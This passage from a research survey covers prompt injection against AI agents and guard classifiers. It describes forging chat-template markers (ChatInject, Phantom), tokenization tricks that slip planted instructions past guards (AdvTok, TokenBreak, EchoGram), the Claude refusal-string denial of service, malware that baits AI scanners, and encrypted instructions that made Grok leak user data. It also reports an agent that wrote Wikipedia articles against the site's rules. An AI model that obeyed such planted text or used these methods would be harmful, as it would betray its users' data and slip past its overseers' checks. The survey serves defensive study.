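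Agents tend to complete fewer user tasks under these attacks. Qwen3 completed 80.7% of user tasks without an attack, 50.9% under the plain instruction and 28.3% under the forged one. Kimi K2 completed 77.2%, 71.5% and 35.0%. gpt-oss fell from 66.7% to below 20% under either attack because it kept making extra tool calls until the run ended. AutoInject's suffixes often left the user's task intact, so a victim of ChatInject has a better chance of noticing that something went wrong.

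### Markers borrowed from another model

Forged markers usually work much better when they copy the target model's own markers than when they copy another model's. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed 57% of the instructions wrapped in its own markers and at most 0.3% of those wrapped in any other model's. Another model's markers work better when they resemble the target's. Kimi K2's template is close to Qwen3's, as measured by comparing the internal vectors that a smaller Qwen3 model produces for each, and Kimi's markers succeeded against Qwen3 in 47.0% of AgentDojo cases. Grok-2's markers, the least similar, succeeded in 19.2%.

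Developers of closed models don't publish their templates, so Chang and colleagues tried markers from open models on three closed ones. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss's markers raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more resistant. Markers from Google's open Gemma 3 raised the rate only from 8.2% to 10.3%, and five of the six other sets made the attack less successful than plain text. On InjecAgent, every set made the attack on Gemini more successful, though sometimes only slightly.

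Chang and colleagues infer that closed models use templates much like those of related open models. This is plausible for GPT-4o, but the evidence from Grok-3 is less clear. On InjecAgent, attacks on Grok-3 succeeded in 50.9% of cases with Gemma's markers but in only 19.7% with those of Grok-2, the related open model.

An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on can also wrap the planted text in several models' markers at once. On three open models, this succeeded more often than using plain text, and the results varied less than when guessing a single model's template.

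### Defences against ChatInject

Three of the defences that Chang and colleagues tried work through the prompt. The developer can warn the agent about planted instructions, put delimiters around tool results and tell the agent to ignore any instructions inside them, or repeat the user's request after each tool result. On Qwen3 and Grok-3, attacks with forged markers succeeded more often against each of these defences than plain planted instructions did with no defence. The defences may still have made the forged markers somewhat less effective.

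Two separate detectors, an open classifier and the commercial Lakera Guard, lowered the attack's success rate. They were better at catching the dialogue with forged markers than the same dialogue in plain text, so the markers that make the attack work on an agent can also make it easier to detect. But when either detector flags a tool result, it discards the whole result, including the data the agent needs, so the user's task often fails.

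A simpler defense is to delete anything that looks like a marker, but a filter that looks for exact strings would miss altered markers, which can still work. When Chang and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the template's characters, attacks with the damaged markers still succeeded more often than plain text on three models. Replacing the letters with look-alikes from other alphabets removed nearly all of the benefit. On Qwen3, the success rate fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as without markers.

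### Searching for a template automatically

In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) replaced this guesswork with a program called Phantom, which searches for a template that will work on a model whose real template the attacker has never seen. Each candidate has three parts: a fake end to the tool's output, a fake reply from the assistant and the start of a fake request from the user.

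Phantom starts with 78 published templates. Language models rewrite these into 3,833 variants, and small changes to spacing, brackets and encoding produce more than 20,000. Because the templates have no natural order to search, a small language model learns to compress each one into a short list of numbers and to rebuild it from them. Similar templates get similar numbers. This lets Phantom run 100 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, which uses past trials to predict which numbers are worth trying next.

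Testing each candidate with a real attack would be slow and risky, so Deng and colleagues used a harmless substitute. They told the model to number its replies and planted a template containing an invented second reply. If the model numbered its next reply three instead of two, the forgery had worked, because the model had counted the invented reply as its own.

On AgentDojo, the templates succeeded 79.8% of the time on average against seven closed models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The rate was 54.1% for an unmodified template from each model's open relative, 39.9% for an ordinary planted instruction and 38.5% for ChatInject. ChatInject's forged markers thus gave it no advantage over plain text, a less favorable result than its own paper reported. Deng and colleagues had replaced ChatInject's wording with Phantom's to isolate the effect of structure, so the difference may partly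 reflect how well each wrapper suits the words inside it.

Defences had mixed results on AgentDojo's office tasks. Against GPT-4.1, Phantom succeeded in 76.0% of cases with no defence, 76.6% with delimiters around tool results and 74.0% with a filter that strips tags. The filter was better at stopping unoptimised templates. On Qwen3-Max, it cut the success rate of a copied template from 53% to 14%, but Phantom's rate fell only from 68% to 42%. A trained injection detector reduced Phantom's success rate on GPT-4.1 to 18%, but it also cut the share of user tasks that the model completed under an ordinary injection from 76% to 25%.

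Deng and colleagues also tested Phantom on 942 commercial agents inside a large technology company and found 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed. In one case, they planted a template in the comments of public web pages. When Agentbay, an agent on Alibaba's cloud, visited a page to summarise it, the comment took over the agent and gave the researchers full control of its cloud desktop. Many of the models in these benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are no guide to today's best systems, but the confirmed flaws show that the attack works outside simulated workplaces.

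### The marker's text or its token

These experiments don't show whether the model responds to a forged marker's visible text or to the reserved token id it may also have. Chang and colleagues reached their models through hosted services, where an outsider can't see which ids the server produces. Their test with look-alike letters can't separate the two either, because the letters changed both the text and the ids.

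Zhan and colleagues designed *Same Bytes, Different Authority* to do so. They ran open-weight models themselves and fed them token ids directly. Their forged block closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn containing the attacker's instruction and then reopens the user's turn. They compared three encodings of exactly the same text:

- Reserved: each forged marker reaches the model as its single reserved token.
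- Split: the same characters reach the model as ordinary subwords.
- Matched: the markers keep their reserved tokens, but the researchers break up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the prompt has as many tokens as in Split.

They needed Matched because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and unusual tokenization can change a model's behaviour by itself, as Geh and colleagues found with harmful requests. Matched and Split contain the same text and the same number of tokens, and differ in whether the forged markers keep their reserved ids. The difference in attack success rate (ASR) is the identity gap:

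$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{Split}).$$

In 400 InjecAgent cases where the attacker wants the agent to call a harmful tool, the attack on GLM-4.5 succeeded 71.5% of the time under Reserved, 71.1% under Matched and 11.1% under Split. The extra tokens therefore lowered the success rate by only 0.4 points between Reserved and Matched. The identity gap, Matched minus Split, is $71.1 - 11.1 = 60.0$ points, equivalent to 240 of the 400 cases.

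The table also includes a version with role names written as plain words, without markers. The gaps are calculated from unrounded rates, so some differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded rates beside them.

| Model | Attacker's aim | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain words | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful action | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
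| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful action | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.3% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful action | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 76.9% | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful action | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
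| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% | 0.5 |

The reserved ids account for most of the attack's strength on three of the four model families. On Llama-3.1, the attack was even less effective with split markers than with plain words. The result held when Zhan and colleagues moved the extra tokens next to the markers, sampled different cases and ran the models with different software.

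Qwen3-8B differs in that its gap is 8 points for harmful actions and statistically indistinguishable from zero for data theft. Split markers still beat plain words by about 50 points, so the attack's success on this model comes from the marker text itself. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B, but by less than 10 on the other models.

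Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. With the reasoning switched off, the attack's success rate under Split fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the attacks with reserved ids became slightly more successful, so the gap between them grew from 8 to 50 points. Zhan and colleagues' explanation is that a reserved marker directly signals a new turn, whereas the model has to infer the new turn from the text when the marker arrives in pieces.

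The gaps were smaller in AgentDojo's longer tasks, where the attacks succeeded less often. Across 409 pairs of user task and attacker goal, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. On the banking tasks, splitting the markers cut the attack's success rate against Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%, while the model completed about as many user tasks as before.

### What the reserved token carries

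Since a model works only with the vector that each id selects, Zhan and colleagues next kept the sequence fixed and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers' positions. On Llama-3.1, the attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with the original vectors, 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the marker's subwords, and 98.4% with the vector of the closest ordinary token. So an ordinary token can be as effective as the reserved one if their vectors are close enough.

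The vector of a reserved token with a different function in the template worked nearly as well (96.1%). On Qwen3-8B, the attack also stayed at full strength with a different reserved vector, but not with the closest ordinary vector.

The vector seems to signal a boundary between turns more than the rank of the supposed speaker. When the forged block named the user instead of the system, the identity gap changed by less than 3 points on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B. But it was 25 points smaller on GLM-4.5, because that model's split user marker was a much more effective forgery than its split system marker.

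Models appear to learn this response in instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Zhan and colleagues compared three tuned models with their base versions. Base models don't stop at the end of a turn, so counting completed attacks would be unfair. The researchers instead compared each model's raw scores, or logits, for starting to write the name of the attacker's tool and the name of the user's tool. They then measured how much reserved markers shifted the difference towards the attacker's tool. For Qwen3-1.7B, the shift was 0.15 in the base version and 7.82 after tuning. It rose from -0.46 to 0.68 for Qwen3-8B and from -2.60 to 0.33 for Seed-OSS-36B.

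All of the tuned models favoured the reserved marker, though by very different amounts, while none of the base models clearly did. This makes sense if tuning shows a model these markers only where a turn really begins or ends, since it would then include no examples of fake ones.

### Two objections

Deng and colleagues had earlier run nearly the same comparison on Qwen3-8B and found no effect. Splitting the forged role markers into single characters changed the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call from 100.00% to 99.99%. Removing the brackets around the markers lowered it to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on a tag-like structure rather than on particular special tokens.

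Zhan and colleagues reply that this measure had no room to fall. To imitate it, they started a tool call on the model's behalf and read off the probability that the model would name the attacker's tool. Splitting the markers into characters moved this from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen3-8B, much as Deng and colleagues had found, but from 95.5% to 55.7% on Llama-3.1. When they let Qwen3-8B run freely and counted successful attacks, the same splitting cost the attacker 54 points. (A reading taken after the tool call has begun also leaves out the cases in which the agent would have called no tool at all.)

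The reply explains the null result well, but the 54 points overstate the effect of the reserved ids on Qwen3-8B. Cutting a marker into single characters disrupts it much more than splitting it into the usual subwords. In a direct comparison, using single characters instead of subwords accounted for about 47 of the points, and losing the reserved ids for about 8. Deng and colleagues were largely right that Qwen3-8B responds to the text of the markers, but their conclusion doesn't extend to the other three families.

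In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue more broadly that models identify the speaker mainly by how a text sounds. To test this, they built role probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). Because the words were identical under every marker, a probe could learn only how the markers affected the activations.

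They then applied the probes to real conversations and found that genuine markers had little effect when the style of the text contradicted them. In a chat about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's. When they marked text written by users as a tool result, it still registered as user text with a probability of 76% to 88% across four models.

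Attacks succeed more often when this misreading is stronger. Ye and colleagues placed one fixed instruction to leak a file in 212 frames, some of which stated in plain words that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded in 2% of the cases where the instruction registered least as user text and in 70% of those where it registered most.

Planting forged reasoning that imitated the model's own raised the success rate of a file-stealing attack to between 56% and 70%. Most of the models tested had obeyed the plain instruction at most 2% of the time. In a related test on chatbots, rewording the forged reasoning to remove the model's style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because only the style changed.

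Both accounts can be right, since the experiments tested different things. Ye and colleagues put a genuine marker at the start of a tool result, followed by text whose style conflicted with it, and the style had more influence. Zhan and colleagues held the style constant and put a forged reserved token directly before the planted instruction, which made a large difference in three model families. The choice of models matters too. Ye and colleagues probed gpt-oss, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3. Only Qwen3 appears in both studies, and Zhan and colleagues also found that text matters most in that family. Running the role probes on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS with both encodings would be a fairly direct way to settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

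Genuine role markers change behaviour in at least some settings. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) took a false statement from a model's own reasoning and presented it again, word for word, as a message from the user, a tool or a memory store. In ten of twelve combinations of model and subject, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Part of that effect came from setting the statement apart in its own block, and each combination had only 30 cases, but the result still suggests that models don't ignore role labels entirely.

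### The tokenizer setting and its gaps

If forged markers are much more effective when encoded as reserved ids, the operator of an open-weight model can defend against them by making sure that outside text never produces those ids. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that vLLM, a common program for serving models, by default turns a marker typed inside a tool result into the reserved token. Software from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, has a tokenizer setting that encodes such markers as ordinary text, so a forged role marker reaches the model as it does in the Split condition.

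The setting re-encodes only the tokens labeled special in a model's configuration file and leaves other added tokens whole. Many developers label their role markers special but not the markers around tool calls and tool results, which are closest to untrusted text. The operator gets no error message when those markers are left whole.

Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. These used 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, of which 33 exposed between 1 and 19 such tokens to attackers. The count includes markers for the model's reasoning as well as for tools. Those 33 configurations cover 255 of the models, including Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss expose none of these tokens.

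An attacker can use the uncovered tokens to end the real tool result and open a fake one. On the four models tested, reserved ids raised this attack's success rate by 9 to 20 points. The success rate of a forged system turn was 18 to 51 points higher than that of a forged tool result, so the setting blocks the more dangerous forgery even where its coverage is incomplete.

To close the rest of the gap, Zhan and colleagues encode trusted and untrusted parts of the prompt separately, and for the untrusted parts they remove the step that recognises reserved tokens. This has to happen in the call to the tokenizer, because if the server joins the parts into one string and tokenizes that, the markers become reserved tokens again. Calling the inner merging routine directly seems to work on the markers but silently drops emoji and leading spaces.

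The full method changed no tokens in 545 normal tool outputs from AgentDojo. In 57 tasks without an attack, the agent completed 69.0% with the defence and 64.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The operator needs to know which parts of a prompt came from outside, and people who only rent access to a hosted model can't make this change themselves.

### Attackers who avoid the reserved tokens

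In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had already looked for a way around such filters. In their attack, the user jailbreaks a chatbot by forging the start of an agreeable reply inside their own message. Without any filter, the attack got harmful answers to 62.0% of requests on average across four open models, compared with 28.0% for the requests alone. This is about as effective as established jailbreaks that rely on wording.

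In case a platform deletes reserved tokens, Zhu and colleagues replace each one with an ordinary token whose vector is close to its own. The usual measure of closeness, which compares only the vectors' directions, gave poor substitutes on some models because ordinary tokens there have much longer vectors than reserved ones. They therefore used straight-line distance, which reflects both direction and length. This method requires the model's vectors, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight.

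Zhan and colleagues tested the same idea against agents whose tokenizer split every reserved marker into subwords. For each model, they tried 115 to 133 alternative spellings on one set of cases and used the best spelling on another set. The table shows the attacker's highest success rate for harmful actions.

| Model | No defence | Defence, six fixed respellings | Defence, full search |
|---|---|---|---|
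| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |

The defence looks strong on three of the models when tested against the six respellings fixed in advance, but it removes only 2 to 12 points against the full search. On those three models, the most successful spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector is close to the marker's, and the result needn't look like a marker to a human reader. On Llama-3.1, changing the marker's letters and punctuation never exceeded 59% success in the trial cases. On Qwen3-8B, which responds more to the text, a slight misspelling of the real marker was enough.

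## Text that a filter and a model split differently

A forged marker only has to work on the agent, but if a guard classifier screens the text first, the attacker has to get past two models. The two may split the same characters into different tokens, so the classifier can receive meaningless fragments of a planted instruction that the agent's model can still interpret.

### An attacker who chooses the split

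Geh and colleagues got models to answer harmful requests by changing only how the text was split into tokens. They first tested how far a split could differ from the canonical one before a model stopped understanding the text. Three open models of one to seven billion parameters answered 15 multiple-choice questions, each under 128 random splits at every distance from the canonical split. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew. When the request was for malware that would disrupt a bank, the canonical split tended to get the least useful answers. Llama 3's compliance rose with distance and then fell, probably because the model understood the request less well.

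Random sampling is a slow way to find a good split, so they wrote a search called AdvTok. It starts from some split $v$, considers every neighbouring split $u$ (those at distance two), and moves to the one that makes an agreeing reply most likely:

$$v \leftarrow \arg\max_{u \in \text{Ne}(v)} p(r \mid q, u).$$

Here $r$ is an agreeing opening like those GCG uses, and $q$ is any text before the request. The program repeats this step a fixed number of times. Small steps are enough because a chain of neighbours connects any two splits of a string.

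The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for useful compliance with the harmful requests in the AdvBench set. AutoDAN is an older jailbreak method that evolves text around the request.

| Model | Canonical split | GCG | AutoDAN | AdvTok | AutoDAN with AdvTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.275 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.170 | 0.429 | 0.150 | 0.390 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.239 | 0.214 | 0.670 |

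AdvTok was clearly the best method on Llama 3, but AutoDAN beat it on the other two models. Combining the two methods worked very well on OLMo 2 and badly on Llama 3, perhaps because Llama 3's safety training included known jailbreaks.

Geh and colleagues also gave these splits to two guard classifiers, without searching for new ones. Llama Guard missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests under the canonical split and 16.2% under AdvTok's. ShieldGemma didn't offer much protection even under the canonical split, where it missed 53.3% of the requests, and it missed 63.3% under AdvTok's.

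One of their experiments resembled prompt injection. They took a harmless user request, appended text telling the model to be offensive, and tried 440 combinations of request, planted text and target reply. Unusual splits of the planted text consistently raised the success rate. But the model had no tools, and success meant only that it printed the offensive phrase.

### Who controls the token ids

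In that experiment, the attacker set the token ids of the planted text, which the sender of an email can't do. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't work against a service that accepts only text. Their search also needs the model's output probabilities, which many closed services withhold.

Adversarial tokenization therefore threatens an agent only if the attacker controls the software that feeds the model, or if the service accepts raw token ids from outside. Such a service could convert incoming ids to text and tokenize the text again. A small drawback for honest callers is that the model may receive different ids from the ones they sent, because different ids can stand for the same characters (Llama 3's vocabulary has 309,862 such pairs).

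An outsider who can plant only characters has to choose them so that the guard's own tokenizer produces the bad split.

### TokenBreak

*TokenBreak* (Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, in which small changes to telltale words, such as an extra letter at the front, break them up for the classifier but leave them recognisable to the target model. The researchers tested nine text classifiers that screen for prompt injection, toxic language or spam.

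How much harm an extra letter does depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a spam filter relies heavily on the word "lottery" and receives "clottery". WordPiece, a common tokenizer, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest. It might take "clot" and leave "tery", so the filter doesn't receive the token "lottery". Byte-pair encoding can fail similarly when the extra letter changes the series of merges.

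A Unigram tokenizer instead compares whole splits. Every vocabulary entry $v_i$ has a probability, and the tokenizer picks the split with the highest total:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v} \sum_i \log p(v_i).$$

Splitting "clottery" into "c" and the common word "lottery" will probably score better than splitting it into "clot" and the rare fragment "tery", so the word "lottery" stays intact as a clue.

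The test results fit this account. The attack in *TokenBreak* misled classifiers that use byte-pair encoding or WordPiece but had a 0% success rate against those that use Unigram. Since models of one family usually share a tokenizer, an attacker who knows the family can often predict whether the attack will work. *TokenBreak* also proposes putting a Unigram tokenizer in front of a vulnerable classifier, which helps without retraining but doesn't stop every attack.

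The evidence that the target still understands the altered text is weaker, because this was tested on only one small model. A stronger model would probably understand misspellings better, so the attack may be more useful against capable agents than that test suggests.

Larger classifiers have the same weakness. *Emoji Attack* (2024) tested four open language-model judges, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, on harmful text with extra characters inserted inside words. A single space inside a word could change a verdict.

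### Llama Prompt Guard 2

In the same month, Chester (2025), a security tester at SpecterOps, misled a guard that uses Unigram, so the result for Unigram does not provide a simple rule for choosing a guard. *Tokenization Confusion* describes this work on Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter classifier that labels text as a prompt injection or as safe.

The guard rated an ordinary injection 99.7% likely to be malicious. When Chester put hyphens inside the key words, the guard rated the new version 98.9% likely to be safe. OpenAI's o3 could still understand the hyphenated text, but Chester thought a small guard like this would more often protect smaller models, which might not understand it. So he looked for text that would mislead the guard and still read as fairly normal English.

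The attack exploits the guard's removal of spaces before it splits text into tokens. This makes spaces inserted inside words useless to an attacker, but it also removes the real boundaries between words. "Now here" and "nowhere" become the same letters, and the tokenizer has to infer where each word ends. If an attacker carefully chooses the word next to a telltale one, the tokenizer can group letters from both and leave the rest of the telltale word in fragments. The target model keeps the spaces and receives the words intact if it uses byte-pair encoding, as most open models do.

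Chester used a tool that shows which tokens drive a guard classifier's verdict, then searched the guard's vocabulary for neighbouring tokens that would break them up. The guard rated one resulting prompt 82% likely to be safe and another 99%. The open model Qwen interpreted the first prompt correctly and generated reasoning in favour of obeying it. These are single examples, and Chester gives no success rate and no reliable method for writing text that gets past the guard and that the target obeys. But they show that the 0% result for Unigram in *TokenBreak* applies to only one way of altering words.

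Broken words can be detected because they make the same text take more tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes flagging text with unusually few characters per token, mainly to catch ciphers and other encodings. The check takes little compute and suits text that is scrambled throughout, but it would do little against one altered word in a long email. If a 400-character message takes 100 tokens, an extra letter that adds two tokens lowers the average only from 4.0 to 3.93 characters per token.

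### EchoGram

An attacker can also leave the planted instruction unchanged and add a string that changes the guard's verdict on it. In *EchoGram*, Schulz and Yeung (2025) of HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, call such strings flip tokens. In an internal test, a short, meaningless suffix found with their method made an older version of the company's own classifier accept a simple injection.

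The weakness comes from the guard's training data rather than from how it splits text into tokens. Developers typically train a guard classifier on one pool of attacks and one pool of harmless text. If a sequence is common in only one pool, the guard can learn to treat it as evidence for that pool's label. Schulz and Yeung looked for such sequences by comparing public datasets or, when they had the guard itself, by trying tokens from its vocabulary. They scored each candidate by how many verdicts it flipped across 100 prompts.

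On Qwen3Guard-0.6B, an open guard model, single tokens flipped only some verdicts, but pairs worked on a much wider range of harmful requests. The same pairs also worked on the larger, four-billion-parameter version. In one demonstration, GPT-4o followed an injection despite the added string, which was nonsense to it.

Flip tokens can also make a guard flag harmless text. Schulz and Yeung worry that attackers could overwhelm a security team with false alarms. The effect on an agent might be more direct. The detectors that Chang and colleagues tried against forged markers discarded the whole tool result when they flagged it, so a flip token in one planted review could keep an agent from seeing the entire page of reviews. This is an inference that Schulz and Yeung didn't test. They also give no overall success rates, so it is hard to judge how often a flip token works on a guard that its developers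 keep updated.

### Single prompts, not agents

None of these attacks on guards has been run against a working agent. Geh and colleagues, *TokenBreak*, Chester, and Schulz and Yeung all measured a classifier's verdict, a model's reply to one prompt, or both. Against an agent, the planted text would have to get past the guard, pull the model away from its user's task, and get it to make a correct tool call. The changes that fool the guard might weaken the instruction, as happened when Chang and colleagues replaced the letters of forged markers with look-alikes and lost nearly all of the markers' benefit.

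The evidence for glitch tokens is weaker still. These are vocabulary entries that rarely or never appeared in a model's training data, often because the tokenizer was built from different text. Their vectors are poorly trained, so the model may behave erratically when one appears in its input. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) lists them among the ways to attack a tokenizer. There seems to be no published case of a glitch token getting an agent past its safeguards, and erratic behaviour isn't much use to an attacker who needs the agent to make a particular payment.

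### The test string that stopped Claude

Refusal-trigger strings, by contrast, have stopped real agents. They set off a safeguard when nothing harmful is happening, which lets an attacker halt the agent but not control what it does.

The best-documented trigger string came from Anthropic. Separate classifiers watch Claude's replies and can cut one off partway, leaving only a code that marks a refusal. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a fixed string that reliably caused such a refusal, so they could test how their software handled it. The page also warned that refusals would continue until the developer removed the refused turn from the conversation.

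That warning is important for an agent that keeps its history. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who could get the string into a document, a support ticket or a tool's output could stop a Claude-based system. If the system stored the string and resent it with each request, all later ones would fail too. The attacker would also learn from the refusal that the system ran on Claude.

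Website owners used the string to keep Claude out. *Blocking Claude* describes how the blogger Aphyr added it to every page of a site to discourage AI-generated spam. In Aphyr's tests, the string ended the chat only when the page marked it as computer code. Claude often read a stored copy of a page, so a newly added string could take days to work.

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string on TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Claude that had been writing articles against the site's rules. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent stopped responding after an editor posted it. Another editor tried again some days later, but nothing happened. An editor who looked through the agent's public code found that the operator had apparently changed it between the two attempts.

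The agent published its own account, *The Refusal String Attack* (2026). Its scheduled sessions kept dying whenever they fetched its Wikipedia talk page, with no error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. The logs did show policy violations, so the first attempted fix was to remove the agent's Wikipedia task. That failed, probably because the string was already in the saved context. The operator then cleared the context and added a filter that replaces the string before the model sees it. (Some Wikipedia editors suspected that a person was posing as the agent, so the account deserves some caution.)

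Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer lists it. Refusals now include the policy area, which should make the cause easier to find. They are still marked as successful responses, so an operator who watches only for errors will miss them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to send a refused request to another Claude model.

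### Malware that invites a refusal

Disabling one string left the classifiers in place, and text on a forbidden subject can still trigger them. Malware authors have started using such text against AI systems that inspect code.

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) examines a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. The file opened with text made to look like classified weapons documents, followed by the hidden malicious program. The text was there to provoke a refusal, not to ask the scanner to call the file safe. A refusal helps the attacker if the scanning software treats "no answer" as "nothing found".

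Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis in its chatbot, through its programming interface and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Gemini blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code. Some of the blocked replies had begun to describe the suspicious code before the safeguard erased them, so the planted text hadn't kept the models from detecting it. Cohen tested only one file, in June 2026, and expects the results to change as companies adjust their safeguards.

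In September 2026, WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* reported a similar trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A Russia-aligned group put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment in its script. The attackers hoped the comment would get the script past a scanner, but there is no evidence that it did.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study by the security group Cisco Talos, covers 84 malware samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All the samples contained text aimed at AI analysis, though not all of it was meant to trigger a refusal. The earliest kind was a comment telling any AI reader that the script generated prime numbers, and at least four other groups or individuals copied it word for word. The most effective techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

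Such text has to be readable to work, so a scanner can search for it and treat it as a warning sign. Cohen also advises sending any refused file to a person or to tools that don't use a language model. Such tools would have been enough for the Shai-Hulud sample, since the package supposedly contained only type definitions but ran a program as soon as anyone installed it.

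## Encrypted and invisible instructions

Text has to be readable to trigger a refusal, so an attacker can get an instruction past a filter by encrypting it, if the agent has a tool for running code. The filter receives only meaningless characters, which the agent later decrypts with the tool. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports such an attack, called cryptographic context injection, on xAI's chatbot Grok.

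### The attack on Grok

The attacker publishes an ordinary-looking web page that contains encrypted text, the material needed to decrypt it and an instruction to do so in Python. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok fetches it and decrypts the text in a sandbox (an isolated environment for code), revealing the attacker's real instructions. In Adversa's demonstration, these had Grok collect private details from the user's session, add them to a web address on the attacker's server and open that address. Opening the address sent the details to the server, so the theft didn't depend on the server's response.

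Grok sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every user prompt in the conversation. It did not ask for confirmation or show a warning. Adversa calls the attack "zero-click" because the user doesn't have to follow a link, although they do have to ask Grok about the attacker's page.

A filter that only classifies text misses an encrypted instruction, even though the page contains everything needed to decrypt it. If $m$ is the instruction and $k$ the key, the page contains the ciphertext $c = E_k(m)$ and the material for deriving $k$. The filter classifies $c$, which looks random. The instruction first appears as readable text in the output of the agent's own program, which computes $D_k(c) = m$.

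Adversa argues that this gives the attacker a second advantage, because models scrutinize the output of their own programs less than they scrutinize a web page. That is plausible, but under the instruction hierarchy a program's output has no more authority than any other tool result, and Adversa reports no direct comparison. A fair test would give Grok the same instruction in plain text, in a simple code and in encrypted form. Adversa says that testing would be needed to show whether a weaker encoding would also get past a particular filter.

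The attack was also unreliable. Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* reports that it succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts on Grok 4.5 Fast and that decryption errors caused the failures. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. The errors may occur when the model copies the ciphertext into the program it writes. The cipher includes an integrity check, so a single wrong character makes decryption fail completely.

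### Responses from xAI and Google

Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on June 3, 2026, directly and through its bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and didn't answer further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19, and Adversa published its account the next day, leaving out the working text. SpaceX, which owns xAI, didn't respond to a request from The Register (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*).

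No one seems to have published an independent reproduction of the attack. The Register's coverage and SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) both relied on Adversa's account. Adversa has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells a security platform for coding agents and promotes it in the same post, but it did publish a video of the attack.

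The related attack on Google's Gemini was a jailbreak in which the user supplied the encrypted text. The decrypted text imitated an error message and contained a false notice that the safety policy was off, along with forged reasoning written to look like the model's own. (Ye and colleagues had found that such forged reasoning is also effective in plain text.) Gemini then wrote a forbidden answer about an incendiary weapon and encrypted it before displaying it, so a filter on its output received only ciphertext. A modified version of the attack extracted Gemini's system prompt.

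Adversa's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, told The Register that Gemini couldn't leak data the way Grok did because its Python tool has no access to outside websites. Adversa didn't report the jailbreak to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, but the attack's success rate on Gemini had still fallen sharply by August. Adversa doesn't know whether Google changed its filters, the model or both.

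### The Copilot flaw reported the same week

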